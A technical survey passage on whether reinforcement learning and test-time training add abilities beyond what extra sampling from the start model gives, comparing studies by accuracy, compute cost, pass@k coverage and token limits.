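In the earlier example, the $1,000 spent on training would buy the start model about 83,000 attempts with critic calls, or about 167 extra attempts per problem on a 500-problem test. Giving the start model these extra attempts is fair if the trained model will answer only those 500 problems. If it will answer a million questions, the training costs a tenth of a cent per question, less than a single critic call. If researchers report the training cost and the cost per query separately, readers can do this calculation for their own usage.

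The same trade-off exists for a model's whole training, including pretraining. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much compute to answer queries. By that estimate, the smaller training run saves compute overall only if answering queries with the larger model would have taken less than about 4% as much compute as training it. The estimate comes from comparisons between models of different sizes, so it may not hold for fine-tuning.

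### Retrying as a baseline in 2024

By 2024, developers of coding agents were competing for the highest accuracy on HumanEval. Kapoor and colleagues retested three agents, Reflexion, LDB and LATS, and recorded what they cost. LDB debugs the model's program step by step, and LATS searches through alternative programs.

They compared the agents with three simple baselines. Retry generates a new program until one passes the example tests in the problem description, with at most five attempts. Warming does the same but raises the temperature from 0 to 0.3 and then to 0.5. Escalation starts with a cheap model and switches to a more expensive one after each failure. Every method except escalation used GPT-4 throughout. The table shows averages over five runs, and each cost is the total for all 164 problems.

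| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming was about as accurate as LDB for less than half the price. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored five points lower. LDB gained 3.7 points over a single attempt, but warming gained 3.6 without any debugging, so comparing LDB only with a single attempt could give its debugging too much credit. Retry helped even at temperature 0 because the models' outputs still sometimes varied.

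None of these methods changed the model's weights, so the experiment doesn't directly test training. HumanEval was also easy for GPT-4, and Kapoor and colleagues left open whether reflection and debugging would help more on harder tasks. They recommended plotting accuracy against cost and looking for methods that no other method beats on both.

They also found that tuning a prompt can have its own break-even point. For a question-answering system based on GPT-3.5, an automated search for a cheaper prompt cost $2.71. The new prompt reduced the cost per 100 questions from $0.38 to $0.17 with similar accuracy, so the search paid for itself after about 1,350 questions. A start model with a carefully tuned prompt may therefore also have a one-off cost, though it is usually far smaller than the cost of training.

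### Plotting scores against compute

Most evaluations still give every model the same limit and report one number, which METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls "score at fixed expenditure". In 2026, several researchers argued for reporting a curve instead. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Noam Brown argued that single scores hide what models can do and trends that matter for safety. Mirzaei's curves of majority-vote accuracy against tokens are a small-scale example.

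The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the most detailed evidence in *More compute, more capability*. Its researchers gave agents different token budgets and recorded how many tasks they solved with each. In a set of hacking tasks, about 8% were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. The researchers also estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, each model could complete with 80% reliability. For one recent model, this rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million.

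Newer models gained more from large compute budgets than older ones, so a low limit made progress look slower than it was. On HealthBench, a medical test, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, as in programming.

These comparisons were between generations of models, but the same problem can arise when comparing a start model with its trained version. A low compute limit may hide the benefit of training if the trained model is better at using a long run, or the start model's advantage if that model needs many separate attempts. A curve of performance against compute would show both effects, provided the researcher says whether the compute went into one long run or several short ones.

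Producing a curve of results against budget can be expensive. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. A researcher can save money by running an agent once at the largest budget and noting when it first succeeds, which gives its result at every smaller budget. This works only if the agent doesn't change its behaviour depending on the budget.

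### Training on the problem itself

So far, we have treated training as a one-time use of compute that can be spread over later queries. But when someone trains a model on a single hard problem to find the best possible solution, all the compute counts toward that problem. Training and sampling then use the same attempts and the same scorer.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a method of this kind, called TTT-Discover. It starts from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In each of 50 steps, the model makes 512 attempts at the problem, a program scores them, and the algorithm updates the model's weights. The full run makes 25,600 attempts and costs around $500.

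TTT-Discover differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in two ways. It keeps its earlier solutions and has the model start new attempts from the promising ones. It also rewards rare excellent attempts more than a good average. Ordinary training maximises the average reward R, while TTT-Discover maximises

log(average of e^(βR)),

where a larger β gives more weight to the best attempts. Suppose one strategy always scores 1, and another scores 5 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average, 1 against 0.5. With β = 2, however, the formula gives 2 for the first strategy and 7.7 for the second. For someone who needs only one excellent solution, the second strategy is the better choice.

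Yuksekgonul and colleagues also drew 25,600 independent attempts from the original model and kept the best. The table compares the two methods on mathematical bounds, programs for graphics processors (kernels), programming contests and a method for cleaning up biological data. The last column gives the best earlier result by people or AI.

| Problem | Better if | Best-of-25,600 | TTT-Discover | Best earlier result |
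|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380906 | 0.380876 | 0.380924 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.51004 | 1.50287 | 1.50314 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9344 | 0.9591 | 0.9610 |
| TriMul kernel (µs) | Lower | 5,390 | 1,161 | 1,371 |
| MLA-Decode kernel (µs) | Lower | 2,286 | 1,669 | 1,654 |
| Contest: fishing net | Higher | 554,171 | 567,062 | 566,997 |
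| Contest: production plan (millions) | Higher | 772.43 | 848.41 | 848.37 |
| Denoising cell data | Higher | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

TTT-Discover beat best-of-n on every problem, by a wide margin on some, though best-of-n also improved on the earlier record for the Erdős problem. Both methods made the same number of attempts, but TTT-Discover used more compute because it also updated the model's weights.

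Best-of-n also never built on an earlier solution, so training was not the only difference between the two methods. Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated the effect of training from the effect of building on earlier solutions, using the TriMul kernel. The table gives the runtime of the fastest program in microseconds. They measured it with their own software, so the last figure differs slightly from the official one above.

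| Training | Every attempt from scratch | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| For the average reward | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| For the best attempts | 5,274 | 1,203 |

When every attempt started from scratch, training reduced the runtime by at most 1.5%. Building on earlier solutions reduced it by 61% without training, from 5,352 to 2,061, and training for the best attempts then reduced it by another 42%, to 1,203. A fair measure of what training added is therefore the drop from 2,061, not the whole drop from 5,352. Each figure comes from the single fastest program in a run, so the small differences could be due to chance.

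Training may not be the best way to learn from earlier attempts either. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced TTT-Discover's weight updates with notes in which the model recorded practical lessons and useful ideas, and kept the rest of the method. With gpt-oss-120b, the notes gave slightly better results than training on all three mathematical problems they tried. On the Erdős problem, for example, the bound (lower is better) was 0.380862 with notes, 0.380876 with training and 0.380945 with neither.

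Liu and colleagues report that using the notes took 83–85% fewer arithmetic operations than training but only 48–58% less running time, so the saving depends on which of the two is measured. They took the scores for training from the original papers instead of running it again, which makes the small differences in quality less certain. *HarnessTTT* (2026) found the opposite in a different system, where one model writes the software that directs another. With equal numbers of attempts, updating the first model's weights gave better results sooner than updating the text in the prompt.

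### The study with 320 attempts on each side

A month after TTT-Discover, Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, reported that sampling clearly beat training on the problem being solved. The starting model was again gpt-oss-120b, after reinforcement learning on 80 tasks from KernelBench, a set of GPU programming problems. Barnes compared the two methods on five new tasks from the same set, counting an attempt as successful if the program was correct and faster than a reference version.

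Sampling and training each used 320 attempts, 64 per task. Training used 32 attempts per task, updated the weights with GRPO, then used the other 32. Both methods generated about 313,000 tokens, but sampling took 42 minutes and training took about an hour. A variant in which a second copy of the model judged every token also used 320 attempts, but processed about 652,000 tokens.

Barnes reports a success rate of 100% for best-of-64 and 30.6% for the best trained version, averaged over three runs. The first figure is the share of tasks with at least one success among 64 attempts, but the second is the share of individual attempts that succeeded. In the one training run that Barnes describes task by task, at every step at least one of the 32 attempts at each task succeeded, so the trained model would also have scored 100% by the measure used for best-of-64.

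On individual attempts, the sampling side succeeded 39.8% of the time, still 9.2 points more than the trained versions. However, other results suggest that training didn't cause all of this gap. On a second set of five tasks, the sampling side succeeded 36.9% of the time, and the training side succeeded 16.3% of the time after one update. But the training side had scored only 17.5% before the update, when both sides were using the same model. Almost all of the gap on these tasks therefore existed before training began, and it is too large to be likely due to chance.

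In the run with task-by-task results, one update raised the success rate from 37.5% to 40.0%. With a smaller step size, the success rate reached 55.0% before falling again. The study is stronger evidence that a few steps of ordinary reinforcement learning have small, unstable effects than that sampling works better.

| | TTT-Discover | Barnes |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per problem | 25,600 | 64 |
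| Problems trained on together | 1 | 5 |
| Updates | 50 | 1–5 |
| Builds on earlier solutions | Yes | No |
| Training favours | The best attempts | The average |
| Aim | Set a record | Beat a reference program |

These differences explain much of the disagreement between the conclusions. Barnes estimates that best-of-16 succeeds on the first five tasks 99.9% of the time, so no method could do noticeably better by that measure, whereas a record has no such ceiling. The results also agree where the methods are most alike. In TTT-Discover's own tests, ordinary reinforcement learning without earlier solutions hardly improved on best-of-n.

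Barnes suggests instead that kernel programming gives a detailed score for every attempt, so a model might learn what it can within a step or two, while scientific discovery gives useful scores less often and needs longer training. This explanation doesn't fit well, because TTT-Discover's scores were also continuous and its largest gain over sampling was on a kernel. Barnes also states that TTT-Discover lacked a comparison with best-of-n at matched compute. It did compare the two at the same number of attempts, but didn't count the compute used for the updates.

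The study also suggests a way to make fewer critic calls. Finding the fastest of 64 programs normally means timing every correct one. Barnes timed only the three correct programs to which the model had assigned the lowest probability, and found a successful one in each of the ten cases. Ten cases are too few to establish a rule, especially for tasks where the programs are nearly identical.

### Simple baselines for code evolution

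Code evolution builds on earlier solutions: a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, and a scorer selects which ones to keep. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example. The model's weights usually stay fixed, so the question is whether a complicated search finds better programs than simple sampling from the same model.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two baselines. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The first baseline sampled programs independently and kept the best. The second generated a batch of programs, then prompted the model with a random selection of those that ran to get a new batch.

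Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and the batch method did so on six. The table gives four of the results.

| Problem | Better if | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 402 | 438 | 438 |
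| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one run of ShinkaEvolve per problem, so the ranking of the methods on any single problem may be due to luck. At equal cost, the baselines took 1 to 3 hours per problem and ShinkaEvolve took about 10, because more of the baselines' work could run in parallel.

The batch method is also a useful baseline for training on a single problem. It builds on earlier programs without updating any weights or favouring programs with high scores. If a trained system beats only independent samples, its advantage may come from using earlier solutions rather than from training.

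The prompt and the way researchers set up the problem sometimes mattered more than the search method. With a prompt full of expert hints, ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in three runs out of three, but with a plain prompt it did so in only one. On another problem, Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the mathematical formulation so that programs could search a larger class of functions. With the same $20 budget, the bound then improved from 0.3521 to 0.3482 for all three methods. That budget doesn't include the time the researchers spent finding the new formulation.

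## Whether training adds anything that more attempts cannot

Many researchers think that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already give before training, without adding new ones. They call this sharpening.

For a single problem, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The start model solves the problem within k attempts.
2. At least one of those successes comes from sound reasoning, not from a guess.
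3. Someone could realistically make k attempts.
4. Therefore training did not add the ability to solve this problem.

The argument extends to a whole test only if its premises hold for nearly every problem that the trained model solves. A higher pass@k for the start model isn't enough to show this, because the start model could still miss some problems that the trained model solves.

### Which problems the start model already solves

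The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

| Field | Start models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters; Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
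| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Visual mathematics | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The mathematics models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, while the others had some fine-tuning first. In each comparison, the start model and the trained model received the same prompt and used a temperature of 0.6. The prompt contained no worked examples, although tests of pretrained models usually include them. Leaving them out probably exaggerates the gain from training in single attempts, but it makes any win by the start model with more attempts more convincing.

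With one attempt each, the trained models were ahead. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the start models overtook them on all the mathematics tests. On Minerva, the start model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, one trained model began almost 30 points ahead but fell behind as k rose. The programming and visual tests showed the same pattern.

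The researchers also compared which problems each model solved. With 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, a start model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the start model also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the start model also solved 19 of these.

Start models do not always beat trained models at large k, even in the study's own data. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms. All six slightly raised its pass@256 on MATH-500, and three did so on new problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad questions. The table shows two of the algorithms, with GRPO at three stages of training.

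| Training | Omni-MATH, one attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH-500, one attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 96.8% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Early training more than doubled the single-attempt score on Omni-MATH but hardly changed coverage. Further GRPO training raised the single-attempt score by three points but lowered coverage at k = 256 by more than four. Differences of a point or less could easily be noise.

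Part of the loss comes from less varied answers. When the researchers raised a trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the start model's, its coverage improved slightly but remained below the start model's. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, however, raised the score at every k. Pass@k can therefore show when training adds a new ability.

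### Whether the successes are real

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one with probability 1 − 0.999^1,024, or 64%. With so many attempts, a correct answer alone is weak evidence of correct reasoning, even though models don't guess blindly.

To check for correct answers reached by guessing, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* first removes the 12 AIME problems that a model occasionally answered correctly without any reasoning. Among the other 18, it then examines the successful solutions to every problem that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The start model had seven such problems. Five had at least one sound solution, one had none, and one was unclear. The trained model had at least one sound solution for four of six problems. On visual mathematics, both models had at least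 one for seven of eight.

This check and the similar one on GSM8K are fair evidence that many of the start model's rare successes are real. But the numbers are small, and this check tests only whether each problem has at least one sound solution, not what share of the correct answers came from sound reasoning.

That share matters because one reply to the sharpening argument is to count an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. Suppose that on a hard problem in the running example, one in ten of the start model's correct answers has sound reasoning, compared with half of the trained model's. The start model's chance of a sound solution is then 0.5% per attempt, and the trained model's is 1%. With 30 attempts each, the start model is more likely to succeed at least once if only answers count (79% versus 45%), but less likely if the reasoning counts too (14% versus 26%).

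*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Wen, Liu and colleagues score reasoning and reach a more favourable view of reinforcement learning. Such results depend on who or what judges the reasoning. A language model judge might score a trained model's outputs higher for their tidier style, so it needs the same kind of test on both models' outputs as any other critic.

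### Whether anyone could use that many attempts

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 to compare Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained with GRPO.

| Attempts | Start model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

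The start model needed 256 attempts to match the trained model. But in another run, with 16 attempts per problem, its answers averaged about 3,200 tokens and the trained model's about 6,500. The start model can therefore make two attempts with about as many tokens as the trained model uses for one, and at that ratio it matches the trained model with 128 attempts against 64.

All these scores assume an oracle. With a majority vote over 16 attempts instead, the start model solved 16.7% of the problems and the trained model solved 25.8%. The trained model averaged 19.3% with a single attempt in the same run. That is only about three problems out of 120 more than the start model's vote, but it shows that a vote recovers little of the start model's coverage. Whether 256 attempts are practical therefore depends less on the price of tokens than on whether the user can check answers. They may well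 be practical for a formal proof, but for a contest problem with no answer key, the user would have to choose among up to 256 candidates.

### Longer training and help from a teacher

Another reply is that most experiments stop training too early. ProRL (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported that prolonged, carefully controlled reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its starting model could not. The decline under GRPO from 150 to 450 steps suggests the opposite, but the methods differ. ProRL's later version trained for 3,000 steps in total on mathematics, code, science and puzzles. It used a penalty to discourage the model from drifting away from a reference model, which it periodically reset.

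GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, every difference from the average is zero, so the group has no effect on the model. The model therefore learns nothing from the problems that would most extend its abilities, and more training steps alone can't solve this.

In June 2026, Cai and colleagues tried to overcome this with a three-round curriculum. In each round, they sampled up to 256 attempts at every training problem to find the model's current limit. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 problems near that limit, ten that the model being trained rarely solved and ten just beyond its ability. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions, then trained it with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

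Across five start models and three mathematics tests, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while GRPO without it lowered the average by half a point. The start models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed to solve it. The curriculum models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the start models had solved, which left 350 unsolved.

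These gains don't refute the claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens, because the teacher's solutions brought in outside information, and distillation was already known to extend coverage. The main comparison has no model that learned from the teacher's solutions without the later reinforcement learning. Its ordinary GRPO baseline also looks weak. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's single-attempt score on MATH-500 from 17.7% to 24.0%, whereas GRPO in the 2025 experiments raised it from 34.5% to 74.4%. The curriculum's advantage might be smaller against a better-run baseline.

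### Whether the order of training matters

Also in June 2026, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues argued in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* that sharpening depends on what happens before reinforcement learning. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They applied reinforcement learning directly to some copies, and to others after fine-tuning them on written solutions to the same problems.

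After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% and also raised pass@32, though some runs from such early copies failed. When fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score further but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a model mainly refines the solutions if it has already seen them, and otherwise has to find its own.

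The disagreement is partly about which model to call the start model. Fine-tuning raised pass@32 by much more than reinforcement learning later lowered it, so the two stages together expanded the pretrained model's coverage. The result looks like sharpening only when the fine-tuned model is the start model, which is the right choice for measuring what reinforcement learning added.

The order of stages can't be the whole explanation either. The 2025 mathematics models also went directly from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and the models they started from still overtook them, though often at values of k above 32, the largest that Bansal and colleagues tested. Bansal and colleagues also gave their pretrained models eight worked examples in the prompt and their trained models none, so part of the gain may come from learning the expected format. On the harder MATH problems, direct reinforcement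 learning was less effective until they added 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining.

Fine-tuning did better with more varied data. When each problem had about 23 written solutions instead of one, fine-tuning alone beat direct reinforcement learning on both pass@8 and pass@32.

### Answers that run out of tokens

Every score in these comparisons also depends on a token limit. A response that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. Training that makes a model answer in fewer tokens can therefore raise the score without improving the reasoning.

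*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, October 2026) measured how much this contributes. It compared 20 publicly released models, trained with rewards for correct final answers, to the models they started from. The models ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All the starting models were already reasoning models, which write long solutions before answering.

The score for a single attempt is the share of answers that finish within the limit, multiplied by the accuracy of those that do. A change in the score therefore splits into two parts:

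finishing = change in share finished × trained model's accuracy when finished

reliability = start model's share finished × change in accuracy when finished

Suppose the start model finishes 60% of its answers and half of those are right, for a score of 30%. The trained model finishes 90% and gets 54% of those right, for a score of 48.6%. Of the 18.6-point gain, 16.2 points come from finishing more answers and 2.4 from getting a larger share of the finished answers right.

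Yang separated out a third part, called reach, for problems that the start model seems unable to solve. Each model made eight attempts per problem. A problem counts as unsolved by a model only if it finished all eight and got all eight wrong. With U for the problems the start model left unsolved, U′ for those the trained model left unsolved, and n for the number of problems in the test,

reach = (trained model's summed success rates on U − start model's summed success rates on U′) / n.

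The subtraction is needed because eight attempts can easily miss a rare success. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing all eight attempts. So chance will produce some apparent new abilities on both sides, and these should roughly cancel. Yang calculated the other two parts on the problems outside U, so that all three add up to the total change.

At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in how often models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the change in scores, whether scores rose or fell. The start models finished only 12–65% of their physics answers at these limits. To test whether they lacked knowledge or only tokens, Yang picked problems on which a trained model finished more often and scored higher than its start model at 4,000 tokens. On fresh attempts at these problems, the trained models scored 68% and the start models 44%, but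 the start models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. On problems picked at 8,000 tokens, the trained models scored 65%, and the start models rose from 38% to 59% with 64,000 tokens.

A more natural limit is the one that developers used in training. The table gives the average change on physics problems at that limit.

| Trained models | Finishing (points) | Reliability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 whose start models often ran out of tokens | +7.8 | +0.2 |
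| 16 whose start models nearly always finished | +0.2 | +3.2 |
| All 20 | +1.7 | +2.6 |

Reliability rose in all 16 models whose starting models nearly always finished. Reach averaged 0.3 points across the 20 models and never exceeded 2.1 points for any model on any of the four test sets: 300 physics problems, 671 harder ones, MATH-500 and 276 recent contest problems.

### Checking the apparent new abilities

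Yang then checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. The start model made 56 more attempts at each of 121 of these problems and solved 87. Among the remaining 34, the difference between the models disappeared in 22 when both answered again, was only in the form of the answer in nine, and remained in three. Yang read the other 23 cases without running extra attempts and found two more real differences. In five of the 144 cases (3.5%), therefore, the trained model appeared to have solved physics that the start model had not.

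In another check, Yang took 40 problems that the start model solved in one to four of eight attempts and the trained model solved more often. Yang used a language model to look for the step that made the difference. On 12 problems, the only difference was in the form of the answer or in grading. On the rest, the language model identified 26 decisive steps, all of which also appeared somewhere in the start model's attempts. In 17 cases, the start model's wrong attempts contained the step but failed to carry it through.

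These results are good evidence that sharpening explains most of the gain for models of this kind, but how much of the gain it leaves unexplained depends on how reach is defined. Yang counted gains on problems that the start model never solved but also didn't always finish as finishing or reliability. These made up about a tenth of the gain when the start model usually had enough tokens and a third when it didn't. Even with 64,000 tokens, the start models solved fewer than half of the problems in this group that the trained models got right.

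If these problems were counted as unsolved, reach would be 6.7 points for ProRL v2 and would not rise above 2 points for any other model. ProRL v2 also produced two of the five physics successes that held up. Prolonged training may therefore still increase reach, although training length did not predict reach across the models with reported training lengths.

Reach may also be low because of the choice of models and problems. The start models had already learned from stronger models or had extensive earlier training, so further training may have had less to add. Physics made up at most about 1% of the reinforcement-learning data for nearly all the models, and the main physics set included only problems that another model could sometimes solve. Reach was also small on the harder physics set and the contest problems, which don't have that last restriction.

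For other comparisons, Yang recommends reporting the share of finished answers alongside the score and setting the token limit at least as high as in training. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, three of the trained models scored lower on physics than the models they were trained from, but they did not at their own, longer limits. A low token limit can therefore hide a gain from training as well as exaggerate one.

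### The few tokens where the models disagree

If the start model already writes most of the necessary steps, training may need to change only a few decisions. Zhang and colleagues tested this by combining the start and trained versions of Qwen3-4B to write answers. At each position, a program compared the two models' most likely tokens. If the tokens matched, the start model wrote the next token by ordinary sampling. If they differed, the program used the trained model's token.

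When the trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, the start model's single-attempt score on AIME rose from 10.0% to 18.4%. The trained model alone scored 19.3%, so these tokens recovered about 90% of the gain from training. They had large effects because the start model continued from each one. The combined answers were almost twice as long as the start model's own.

The trained model nearly always began with "Alright". Forcing the start model to begin the same way, with no other help, raised its score to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from training. A prompt can supply an opening word without any training, so a fair comparison should arguably give it to the start model, although someone first has to discover the word from the trained model.

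The later choices were harder to imitate. After the same opening, using the start model's own most likely token wherever the models disagreed gave a score of only 14.7%. Rules that inserted "Wait", which the trained model often used before checking its work, reduced the score to 4.5%. In the successful answers that Zhang and colleagues examined, most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words, and only a small share were visible signs of reflection.

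This result shows a weakness in another argument for sharpening. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* measured perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts each token of a text on average. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had low perplexity for the start model, so they looked like answers it might have written itself. But if 96% of the tokens are easy to predict, the average gives little information about the other 4%. Even at a perplexity of 1.1, where most tokens are nearly certain, the probability of a particular 1,000-token answer is 1.1^−1,000, or about 10^−41. A start model may be able to reach the same result in many other ways, and only sampling can show how often it does.

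The combined system also kept more variety than the trained model. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.6% for the start model and 61.4% for the trained one. Its lead over the trained model is unlikely to be chance, but the 95% interval for its lead over the start model runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points. The loss of coverage after training may therefore be avoidable. Each system made the same number of attempts, but the combined system needs more compute per token because it runs both models.

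### What training has to see succeed

Whether a rare ability survives training depends on how often it comes up in training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, November 2026) studied this in a puzzle world simple enough to calculate everything. In most games, a key opens a locked chest 80% of the time, but in a few the lock has changed and only a hammer works. When the lock changes in 5% of games, two failures with the key raise the probability of a changed lock to 57%, which makes the hammer the better choice.

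The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million written games, controlling how often those games showed the switch, and then applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. If the starting model switched often enough, GRPO made it switch reliably. If it hardly ever switched, GRPO made the switch even rarer, because the key kept earning rewards.

The model can learn the new action from a group of attempts only if at least one of them uses it and wins. The expected number of such useful groups in a run predicted whether the model learned to switch to that action. This number is the sum of 1 − (1 − p)^N over all the groups in the run, where p is the probability that an attempt uses the new action and wins, and N is the number of attempts per group. One run in ten learned to switch with about 10 useful groups, half did with 35, and nine in ten did with 80.

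This explains how training can both extend and shrink what a model can do in practice. When the written games showed the switch in only 1 of 232 relevant decisions, none of the runs learned it with the normal budget. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly as predicted from the count. The successful runs usually learned the switch for all nine test obstacles at once. In one run, the switch became far more likely at an obstacle where the model had never tried it during training.

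The threshold of 35 is specific to this toy world, and it moved when the researchers changed the learning rate, the algorithm or the size of the model, but the general point probably carries over to language models. If a language model solves a kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing a success, so it would take about 2,200 groups to get 35 useful ones. A start model's pass@1,000 can therefore include a success that a short training run has little chance of learning from.

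The start model's success rate is still a poor predictor of which problems will improve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examined 18 training runs from two 1.5-billion-parameter start models. It covered problems that a start model had solved at least once, but in no more than about 10% of its attempts. Independent runs from the same start model largely agreed on which of these problems improved, but the average gains for the two start models had a correlation of only 0.25.

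The start model's success rate correlated only weakly with the gains from training, at 0.19 for one start model and 0.29 for the other. Gains from a single existing run by another group predicted a new run's gains better than all the signals available before training. What training can improve therefore seems to depend strongly on the start model, as the sharpening argument suggests, but counting the model's successes in repeated attempts only partly predicts it.

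### Power sampling as a baseline without a critic

If training only sharpens, a sampling method that favours the start model's most likely answers might achieve the same result. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed such a method, which needs no training, labelled data or critic. Power sampling aims to draw each complete answer with probability proportional to

P(answer)^α,

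where P is the start model's probability and α is greater than 1. The larger α is, the more the method favours likely answers.

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model has three possible answers, one that begins with A and has probability 0.40, and two that begin with B and have probability 0.30 each. At a temperature of 0.25, the weights for A and B are 0.40⁴ and 0.60⁴, so the model begins with A only 16% of the time. Under power sampling with α = 4, the weights are 0.40⁴ and 0.30⁴ + 0.30⁴, so it begins with A 61% of the time. Power sampling can therefore avoid a common first step that leads only to unlikely answers.

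Nobody can calculate P(answer)^α for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it by repeated rewriting:

1. The model writes a first block of text.
2. The program picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it.
3. The program either keeps the new version or returns to the old one, with probabilities that depend on how likely the model considers each.
4. After several such rewrites, the model adds the next block, and the process continues.

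If q(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new version from the old one, the program accepts it with probability

min(1, [P(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [P(old)^α × q(new | old)]).

Karan and Du report that power sampling nearly matched GRPO on MATH-500 in single attempts and beat it on HumanEval and on a test of general helpfulness. With several attempts, it also had higher coverage. The GRPO models were trained on mathematics problems, so the results on the other two tests show that power sampling is more general, but not that it would beat a model trained for programming.

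In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling on other start models, with α = 4 and a limit of 8,192 tokens. The "greedy" column gives the score when the start model always picks its most likely token.

| Start model and test | Ordinary sampling | Greedy | Power sampling | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 76.0% | 74.6% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
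| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 46.2% | 46.8% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
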